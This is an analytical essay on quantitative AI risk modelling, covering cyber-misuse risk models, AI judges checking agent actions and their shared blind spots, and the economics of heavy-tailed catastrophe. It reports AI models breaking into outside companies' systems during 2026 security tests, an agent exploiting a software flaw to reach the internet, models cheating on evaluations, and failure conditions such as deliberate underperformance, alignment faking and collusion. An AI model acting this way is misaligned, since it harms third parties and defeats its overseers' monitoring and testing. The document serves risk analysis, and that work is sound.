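The objection is sound, but it applies to only one way of using decomposition. An analyst can also list everything that must go right for the world to be safe and multiply those probabilities, which biases the estimated risk of catastrophe upwards. The chance of catastrophe from the first chain and the chance of safety from the second should add up to 1. If they add up to only 0.4, the shortfall indicates how much the framing affects the estimates.

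### From test scores to dollars

Recent work on AI risk has moved to narrower questions, for which there is more data. Murray and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, proposed a six-step method. They applied it to computer crime in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack produced 560 possibilities. The researchers removed those that were implausible or had little historical precedent, and the cyber study used nine, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. They acknowledge that this selection favours familiar crimes over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program.

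They then build a risk model for each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds, so the model joins them with an AND gate. Finer steps are easier to judge and to match with a test. But if experts imagine different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, the product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

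The third step is to set a baseline without AI, using incident reports, police and industry statistics, and expert review. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. More studies should copy this test, although it involved one person and shows only that he noticed planted errors. He might have missed the researchers' own mistakes, which could have looked more plausible.

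The researchers next needed evidence of what an AI model can do. They looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies paid rewards for finding. Trials with human participants would have been more informative, but they are expensive, and their results apply only to the AI model tested, which developers soon replace.

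In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the risk model. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty, pick about five, and for each one ask the experts a question such as "If this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to succeed in writing the malware?" Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers as a group, then estimate again in private. This method is called **expert elicitation**. One risk model takes up to a month of part-time work by people who understand both AI and cybercrime.

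Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Murray and colleagues fit a bounded curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as dollars, the curve's average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. Each run takes all its inputs from a single expert, so it doesn't mix a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's.

### What the cyber study found

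The researchers approached 43 experts, nine of whom worked through one scenario, in which a ransomware gang attacks small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and asked it to answer as each of them.

According to the estimates, AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The best published benchmark results at the time were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. An AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk considerably further. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from existing AI models, which the simulated experts attributed to better personalised emails and faster research on victims.

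No single factor explained the increases. Murray and colleagues calculated each factor's share by comparing logarithms, because the factors multiply. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the damage from each success, the loss rises eightfold, and by this measure the damage accounts for two-thirds of the increase (log 4 ÷ log 8). Each factor mattered in some scenarios and hardly at all in others, but attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts thought gangs would still lack the infrastructure for many more attacks and would worry about being caught.

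The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The explanation given by the simulated experts was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of a very large value, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ones. Suppose the most likely damage is $1 million and the range is $500,000 to $20 million. The formula gives an average of about $4 million. If an estimator doubles the most likely value to $2 million but narrows the range to $1 million to $4 million, the average falls to about $2.2 million. The risk appears to fall by about half even though the estimator thinks AI makes matters worse. The same problem may have shrunk some of the seven increases, so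 the number of increases is more reliable than their sizes.

In the scenario that both groups judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times as large. A company can't use figures that uncertain to decide whether a risk is tolerable, but a security team could perhaps use them to decide which attack to prepare for first, provided the simulated experts' estimates are too low by a similar factor for every attack. The researchers likewise accept the results for setting priorities but warn against relying on the exact numbers.

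The human experts were not a firm standard either. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts who disagreed strongly with the group reported wide uncertainty, but others did not. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also found wide disagreement among experts. They thought that an AI model able to solve all of Cybench would raise an attacker's chance of success from 25 per cent to between 40 and 65 per cent, so the largest estimated uplift was more than two and a half times the smallest.

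### A network for thresholds

A regulator may care less about the cost of one kind of ransomware than about whether AI-assisted hacking as a whole has become intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), led by Krystal Jackson, presents a method for assessing this. It uses one Bayesian network for the whole system instead of a separate chain for each attack. The network estimates the probability that a threat has crossed a threshold that would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

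The network has separate nodes for defences, so an analyst can see how a change such as better patching affects the estimate. The cyber study, by contrast, focused much more on how attackers would improve than on how defenders would react. The network can also use more varied evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reviews at least 25 possible sources, including automated break-in tests and a benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs.

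This breadth makes the network hard to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, and experts struggled with 50. The arrows also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show how attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other. Analysts can work around that by repeating the network for each month, but this requires many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 specialists, conclude that different questions need different risk models. They suggest building several models of the same danger and using any disagreement between them to help identify which assumptions matter.

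Other researchers favour less precise estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate only three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that any misuse leads to harm. They give likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. A regulator can't use such bands to judge whether a 20 per cent improvement in defences is worth buying, but when two groups of estimators differ tenfold, the evidence supports little more precision.

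### How good are the inputs?

Most current risk models assume that their inputs are uncorrelated, but ten inputs form 45 pairs, any of which may be correlated. Jackson and colleagues say the assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the hospital example, if the errors in all three inputs rise and fall together, the 90 per cent range widens from $33 million–$1.2 billion to $10 million–$4 billion.

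Murray and colleagues deal with some of this by making every estimate depend on the benchmark score, but they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, even though easier crimes attract more criminals. They also point out a more serious dependence: if testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every risk model that uses the score will produce estimates that are too low.

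Uplift is hard to measure, even in an experiment. In a randomised laboratory trial reported in February 2026, Hong and co-authors had 153 novices attempt biology tasks relevant to making a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The main measure was finishing the whole workflow, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group did, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. In a separate analysis that pooled the individual tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

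With so few people finishing, a trial of this size would usually miss a real doubling of the completion rate, so the result doesn't show that the AI models gave no help. It does count against the largest claims about the AI models of that time. But the interval is too wide to be much use to a risk modeller who needs a number for a chain of steps. If the same uplift factor applied to three tasks in a row, the factor for the whole chain could be anything from 0.4 to 18.

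Measurements of ability can vary just as widely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. An analyst who wants to know what the model can do within the rules might count cheating as failure, while an analyst worried about hacking has reason to care whether it can get around them. This roughly 24-fold gap exists before experts begin to estimate how much harm the model's abilities could cause.

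Jackson and colleagues note that current methods may produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things can go wrong. The cyber study leaves out any route to a successful attack that nobody listed, and Murray and colleagues say that it probably underestimates rare, extreme damage. But it also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve, which both push the estimates up. So it isn't clear that the estimate for any one scenario is a lower bound.

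### What validation would look like

Analysts cannot check a forecast of AI catastrophe against a historical record, as engineers can check a flood forecast against river records, so much of the available evidence is about consistency. An analyst can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, or check whether the ranking of factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Murray and colleagues found that switching between two similar benchmarks changed their simulated experts' estimates by less than 4 percentage points. Such agreement is useful, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are adds another problem, because its errors may come from the same source as the danger.

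Predictions made in advance would be a better test. Murray and colleagues propose to publish forecasts of the results of uplift trials before the trials begin. Their ransomware risk model also predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If attacks did not rise, that would be real evidence against the risk model, but a rise would be weaker evidence for it, because AI models, defences and criminal trends all change at the same time. As more criminals use AI routinely, its effect will also get harder to measure, because there will be fewer attacks without it to compare against.

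It makes sense to test the steps of a forecast before the total. In the hospital example, the forecast of 0.4 successful attacks a year implies two in five years. If the true rate were twice as high, the country should expect four. But even if the forecast were right, there would be about a one in seven chance of four or more, and developers would have replaced their AI models several times by then. The number of attempts is much easier to check, since a single year of complete records would distinguish 20 from 40. Hospitals would have to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

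## Layers of protection, and the failures they share

When engineers estimate that a risk is too high, they choose safeguards in a fixed order of preference. They first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they look for a design in which the hazard cannot do harm. After that they add barriers, and they rely on people following procedures only as a last resort.

| Order of preference | For the household boiler | For an AI system |
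|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Heat the house with an electric heat pump instead of gas | Build a system that answers questions but pursues no goals |
| Design it to be harmless | Put the boiler in an outbuilding, where its exhaust cannot reach a bedroom | Use components that developers can prove to be safe |
| Add barriers | Fit a carbon monoxide alarm | Run software that checks each action before the system takes it |
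| Rely on procedures | Book an inspection every year | Tell staff to review the system's work |

The list starts with the protections that depend least on other things continuing to go right. A house without gas cannot have a gas explosion, whatever the residents do. An alarm helps only while its battery works, and an inspection helps only if somebody remembers to book it. Engineers also consider the options at the top first because they are hard to add once the house is built.

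The question-answering system in the table is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it as a system that would explain observations and state its uncertainty, but would not plan or act. That removes one hazard, the AI's pursuit of its own goals, though people could still misuse the answers. Touzet and colleagues favour provably safe components. In all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, engineers combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for the rest. AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees for systems whose internal logic they did not design. Ordinary safety training also aims to make the system harmless by design, but it does not prove that it has succeeded. Developers therefore depend heavily on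 safeguards that sometimes fail, and they use several at once.

### The arithmetic of independence

**Defence in depth** means having several protections, so that people stay safe even if some protections fail. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted the idea. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three layers, and each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

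A **common-cause failure** is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. The usual way to include it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in 1975. An engineer splits each layer's failures into a fraction β (beta) that have a common cause and a remainder that are independent. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, then approximately

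P(all fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If each of three layers fails with probability *p* = 0.1, and a common cause accounts for a fraction β = 0.1 of each layer's failures, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%. This is more than ten times the 0.1% probability if the layers failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Let through by three layers, per 100,000 | Let through by six layers, per 100,000 |
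|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 197 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,073 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 3,034 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first term of the formula does not contain *n*, so extra layers cannot reduce it. At a β of 10 per cent, doubling the layers from three to six removes only 7 per cent of the failures, whereas halving β would remove almost half of them.

Engineers often get β from a checklist. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe one from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has 37 questions about matters such as separation and staff training, and it gives a β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary. The model behind β is crude too, because it assumes that a common cause always defeats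 every layer. For AI, it is better to test the layers together and count how often they fail together than to borrow these percentages.

### Checks on AI agents, tested together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) did this for checks that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as deleting a database. The checks were a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text and four AI judges, which are language models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang ran each check on 560 actions that it should have blocked.

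| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For the two judges, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 46 per cent, far above the range in the engineering checklist. Yang estimates that 32 to 62 per cent of this overlap, depending on the method, arises because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a judge with the rules worked better, presumably because the rules work differently, even though they missed more on their own.

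Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, since seven actions getting past both was too few to tell. The rules were also partly based on two of the three sets of test actions. On the third, which covered cloud computing and similar work, the rules missed 53 per cent. The tests did not include an attacker trying to beat the checks, and one who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

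A layer's score on its own was a poor guide to its value. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges together had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules blocked. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. It missed 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8 per cent if it doesn't. The lower figure is correct only where somebody reads the referrals and stops the dangerous actions.

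The overlap between AI judges' errors may grow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models share more errors when they are more accurate, and when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. A developer that upgrades both its agent and the AI judge monitoring it could therefore raise both models' test scores while making them more likely to miss the same things.

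### Training techniques with the same weak points

Dung and Mai asked a similar question about the techniques that are meant to make AI systems safe in the first place. They compared seven:

- human feedback, in which training reinforces the answers that people prefer;
- AI feedback, in which an AI model does the rating, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system;
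- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions under which each technique might fail. A cross means the technique may fail under that condition. A question mark means that the answer is unclear or that their text and table disagree.

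| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse the extra cost or lower performance | – | – | – | ? | – | × | × |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | × | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| The AI pretends, early in training, to share its developers' goals | × | × | × | – | × | – | ? |
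| AI systems collude | – | × | × | × | – | ? | ? |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | × | × | × | × | × | – | × |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure conditions and differ only on collusion. They are also among the cheapest to adopt, so a developer could easily use all three and count them as three layers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the last condition is the only one under which both clearly fail. Scientist AI has the fewest crosses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it.

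They therefore conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less. Suppose an existing layer fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second layer has the same overall failure rate but fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail together 5 per cent of the time. With a second layer that fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, that figure drops to 3 per cent.

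Dung and Mai based the table on reasoning rather than measurement and call it exploratory. A cross marks any non-negligible chance of failure, so two crosses in the same row could stand for very different probabilities. The overlap among the three cheap techniques is believable because they all adjust a system through much the same training process. The case for combining debate with representation engineering is weaker, since nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading AI system. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch problems that training misses.

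### One contractor, several developers

Incidents in 2026 showed how a common cause can affect several companies. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had broken into another company's system during a security test. Irregular, the contractor running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into outside systems in tests run by Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said these incidents, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic, were all part of the same issue.

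The developers, the models and the companies the models broke into were different, but the test environments shared a mistake. The machines had a live internet connection, while the models' instructions described a simulation or said they had no internet access. This mistake may have weakened two layers of protection. It removed the barrier around the test, and it gave each model a reason to treat real targets as part of an exercise, so any restraint the model had learned towards real systems may not have applied.

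Other incidents that summer had different causes, and better settings at Irregular would not have prevented them. In July, an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, not through a connection a contractor had left open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* notes that OpenAI also reported a problem in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* cites the institute's own report, which counted 19 unauthorised online actions in 122 test runs.

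Constantin concludes that the four companies' incidents were mainly a problem of supplier management. This is true of the open connection, and an analyst estimating how often such errors happen should count the incidents as one event. But models from four developers used the connection to break into real systems, so the incidents are also evidence about the models.

### Looking for shared causes in advance

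Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause of failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a wrong network setting. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several safeguards to that fault, such as a shared test environment. The coupling factors they list include shared design, software, staff, procedures and location.

An engineer finds shared causes of failure by listing everything each layer depends on and looking for items that appear more than once. For an AI agent and its checks, the list would include the underlying model, the training data, the cloud account, the contractor, the staff who can change the settings, and any written assumption such as "this machine is offline". The engineer then adds each shared item to the fault tree as a separate event, connected to every layer it could defeat, and uses β only for the shared causes that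 remain unidentified.

The engineer can also test for couplings between layers, either by giving every layer the same dangerous actions, as Yang did, or by deliberately breaking something the layers share. In a drill, testers could leave a connection to a dummy company open and see whether any other safeguard detects it. A cheaper precaution is for someone who did not set up the network to check that the machine is offline.

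Fixing a root cause reduces common-cause failures and also makes each layer more reliable. Coupling factors need other remedies, mainly separation and diversity. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely.

Each developer saw only its own tests, so none was well placed to find the coupling at Irregular. In early August, Martin asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, but the company declined to say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's incident became public about six weeks later. A regulator that knew which contractors each developer used could have asked all of them at once.

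### When another layer helps, and when it does harm

Layers that share failures are still worth having. Even when a tenth of failures have a common cause, three layers let through about 1 per cent of dangerous actions, compared with 10 per cent for one layer. Yang's second judge halved the misses, even though it was far from independent of the first. If nothing else changes, adding a check that can only block actions never increases the number of dangerous actions that get through, however much it overlaps with the other checks.

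Every check sometimes blocks harmless actions, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the work, so adding checks usually means more interruptions. If three checks each wrongly and independently stop 5 per cent of harmless actions, together they stop about 14 per cent. Staff who deal with that many interruptions may start approving actions without reading them, which weakens human review.

Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risk, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year, and a single AI judge misses 105 of them. The managers add a second judge and, assuming the judges' errors are independent, expect only 11 misses. Since they had been willing to accept 105, they give the agents about nine and a half times as much work. They expect 105 misses again, but at the rate Yang measured they get about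 490, almost five times as many as before they added the second judge.

The new layer leaves the company worse off only if managers know about it, gain something from taking more risk, and respond strongly enough to outweigh its real benefit. Here the second judge halves the share of dangerous actions that are missed, so the company ends up worse off if dangerous actions more than double. Managers who overestimate the benefit are the most likely to take on that much extra risk. They can avoid this mistake by keeping the agents' workload and permissions fixed until they have measured how often both judges miss the same action.

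## Unimagined hazards and heavy-tailed losses

An estimate of expected loss can be badly wrong even if every probability behind it is right. The list of scenarios may leave out events that nobody has thought of. A few extreme losses may also make up so much of the total that the estimate depends on how bad the worst case would be, which nobody can measure.

### Writing down what has not happened

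Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophic events into three classes. Observed events have happened. Imagined events have not, but somebody has described them in enough detail for others to judge. Unimagined events are, in their phrase, ones that God alone knows. An unimagined event becomes an imagined one when somebody writes it down. If nobody does, people learn about it only when it happens. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose writing scenarios on a regular schedule, to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

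To turn events into losses they start from a standard insurance formula, the **compound Poisson process**:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

Here X is the total loss over a period, n is the number of events, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate λ (lambda), so the expected loss per year is λ times the average Z. In the earlier hospital example, λ is 0.4 and each Z is $500 million, again giving $200 million a year. An analyst can estimate λ for observed events by dividing the number of events by the number of years, but imagined events can't be counted, so someone has to judge both their rate and the loss.

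The US government already runs half of such an exercise. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, it sends insurers a description of an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. In one of these data calls, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims in the affected area. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers can work out the losses from the policies they have sold in those streets. The government did not ask them how likely the attack was. For an AI catastrophe, the likelihood is probably harder to estimate than the loss.

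Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write one detailed scenario and pass it to underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate the scenario's probability and cost. The agency adds the result to the estimate based on observed events, then repeats the process with a new scenario. In their main AI example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A scenario this specific also shows where somebody could intervene, for instance by monitoring requests to the AI system or checking who has access to laboratories.

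Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers apart from the underwriters because a writer's job is to make disaster believable, and underwriters who had no part in the story can still judge it extremely unlikely. This separation protects against panic only if the underwriters stay calm. In the formal version of their argument, they assume that underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster grows. That is doubtful, since underwriters have the least experience of the largest disasters. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, one exaggerated scenario could lead a regulator to ban a useful system, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

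### How much the formal results prove

Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history and captures only a fraction π of the imagined risk. The analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × the average loss, using the underwriters' figures for the imagined events. Suppose scenario writers think of an attack on software that many hospitals share, and underwriters give it a 1 in 100 chance per year and a $20 billion cost. That raises the hospital estimate by $200 million a year, to $400 million. An analyst who uses history alone would miss the whole $200 million increase.

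However, the formula measures this shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the correct total is $220 million. Ignoring the scenario then gives a total that is $20 million too low, while including it gives one that is $180 million too high. The comparison therefore shows how far apart the two estimates are, but does not prove that speculation makes the answer more accurate. When Carpenter and colleagues add errors to the underwriters' figures, they assume that the errors average zero.

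They also find that speculation helps most in the early rounds and when other analysts are slow to think of new dangers. This result also depends on an assumed curve for how quickly those analysts improve. The basic formula treats events as independent, although they acknowledge that one newly discovered software flaw could lead to a run of attacks. The mathematics also leaves out some drawbacks of speculation. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system trying to evade control could avoid the actions its supervisors had prepared for, so an agency might have to keep some scenarios secret.

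Two teams that write scenarios independently can roughly estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each team writes 40 scenarios and 20 of them match, the same method gives a total of 40 × 40 ÷ 20, or 80. The teams have found 60 of these, so about 20 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to think of, and teams are more likely to match on the obvious ones.

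### When the average depends on the extremes

A loss distribution has a **heavy tail** if rare, extreme losses make up much or all of the average. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If a is greater than 1, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

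| Tail index | Median loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Average loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the average from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | effectively all |

The median hardly changes from row to row, so an analyst who sees mostly ordinary events will have trouble telling which row applies. Suppose every successful attack on a hospital network costs at least $100 million. The average attack then costs $300 million at a tail index of 1.5 and $1.1 billion at 1.1. But at 1.1, only about 7 per cent of attacks cost as much as the average, so there is almost an even chance that none of the first ten will. At 0.4 attacks a year, fifty years of records would contain about 20 attacks. An index estimated from those records would have a standard error of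 about 0.3, so an analyst could barely tell 1.1 from 1.5.

Carpenter and colleagues say that their framework can handle extreme losses, but their proofs require a loss distribution with a finite average and a moment-generating function. Heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto don't have a moment-generating function. The method can add missing events to the list, but the proofs don't cover those with heavy-tailed losses.

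### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that heavy tails can undermine cost-benefit analysis itself. His **dismal theorem** concerns how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption, with certainty, in the distant future. It has four premises:

1. People dislike risk however poor they become. In the usual formula, an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to somebody with consumption c, where today's consumption is 1 and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to somebody with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to somebody with a hundredth of it.
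2. Future growth is uncertain, and nobody knows how wide the range of outcomes is.
3. Before looking at the evidence, people think a very wide range unlikely but do not rule it out. Their beliefs follow a power law, meaning that the probability shrinks in proportion to some power of the width.
4. They have only a finite amount of evidence.

If growth followed a bell curve of known width, the probability of worse outcomes would fall faster than the value of an extra dollar rose, and the amount people should give up would be finite. When the width is unknown, people have to average over every possible width, which makes the tail heavier. The probability of an outcome then falls only as a power of y, the logarithm of future consumption, while the value of a dollar grows exponentially as y falls. Suppose the power is 10 and η is 2. Going from y = −10 to y = −20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times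 less likely but makes a dollar about 485 million times more valuable. The expected value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite, and so is the amount people should give up. More evidence raises the power but doesn't change this result, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any power.

Weitzman did not think anybody should pay an infinite amount, so he set a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends, and based that level on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If η is 2 and civilisation is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, people should give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of its end. If it is worth 100 times annual consumption, the figure is 33 per cent. Multiplying 0.005 by 1,000 would give five times annual consumption, so a price observed for tiny risks cannot be applied unchanged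 to large ones.

Weitzman's main point still holds when the expected loss is finite. An analyst can cap the losses, but the expected loss then depends on the cap. If losses from hospital attacks had a tail index of 0.5, a cap of $1 trillion would give an average loss of about $20 billion, while a cap of $100 trillion would give about $200 billion. With a thin tail, the same change in the cap would make almost no difference. Weitzman objected to treating small, poorly known probabilities as exactly zero, as an analyst does by cutting off the tail. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details.

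### Replies, and whether they apply to extinction

The climate economist Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the first premise. Under Weitzman's original formula, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million, which is absurd. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the replies to Weitzman into three groups and concluded that only replies of this kind, which concern how people value disaster, fully succeed. But he also showed that a society's combined valuation can be infinitely negative even when each person's is finite, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the total.

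This reply does apply to human extinction, which is a single outcome with a finite loss if the number of people who would otherwise have lived is finite and there is a limit to how good each life can be. The expected loss is then the probability of extinction times a very large number, which depends on how much weight future people should get. Millner notes that standard climate economics avoids this question by implicitly looking at average welfare. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean included extinction explicitly in an analysis of climate policy and found that its risk affected the preferred policy more than ordinary climate damage did.

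Other critics pointed out that an infinite price for the first unit does not justify spending everything. As Millner recounts, Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, argued that once people have saved a reasonable amount for the future, nobody living then will be destitute, so the price of the next unit is finite. This assumes that the savings are certain to arrive. Millner showed that if spending only makes disaster less likely, the infinite result can return. The argument about savings fails for extinction, since nobody would be left to use them. People cannot pay more than they have, but this limit on spending does not cap their potential losses.

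Nordhaus also observed that the theorem does not include any policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their terrible consequences would be irrelevant to the choice between asteroid programmes. By the same reasoning, an AI safety measure should be credited only for how much it lowers the probability of extinction, however bad extinction would be.

Nordhaus's last reply was that there is little evidence for a sufficiently heavy tail. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated a tail index of about 4.2. For falls of more than 70 per cent, the index was about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. He concluded that the infinite result would need an implausibly high aversion to risk, but he seems to have overestimated how high. His formula uses the exponent of the probability density,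 but his estimates are exponents of the cumulative distribution, which are higher by one. After this correction, the result needs a risk aversion (η) of at least 2.4 for the worst disasters. Economists often use a value of 2, which is within the margin of error.

This evidence gives little reason to raise or lower estimates of extinction risk. Some people survived in every country in the data, and no historical record could show how often humanity dies out. Nordhaus also used ice cores to put an upper limit on how much the climate could warm, but there is no comparable physical record for putting a limit on the harm from AI. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes, though he considered climate change more worrying, a judgement he admitted rested on little more than intuition.

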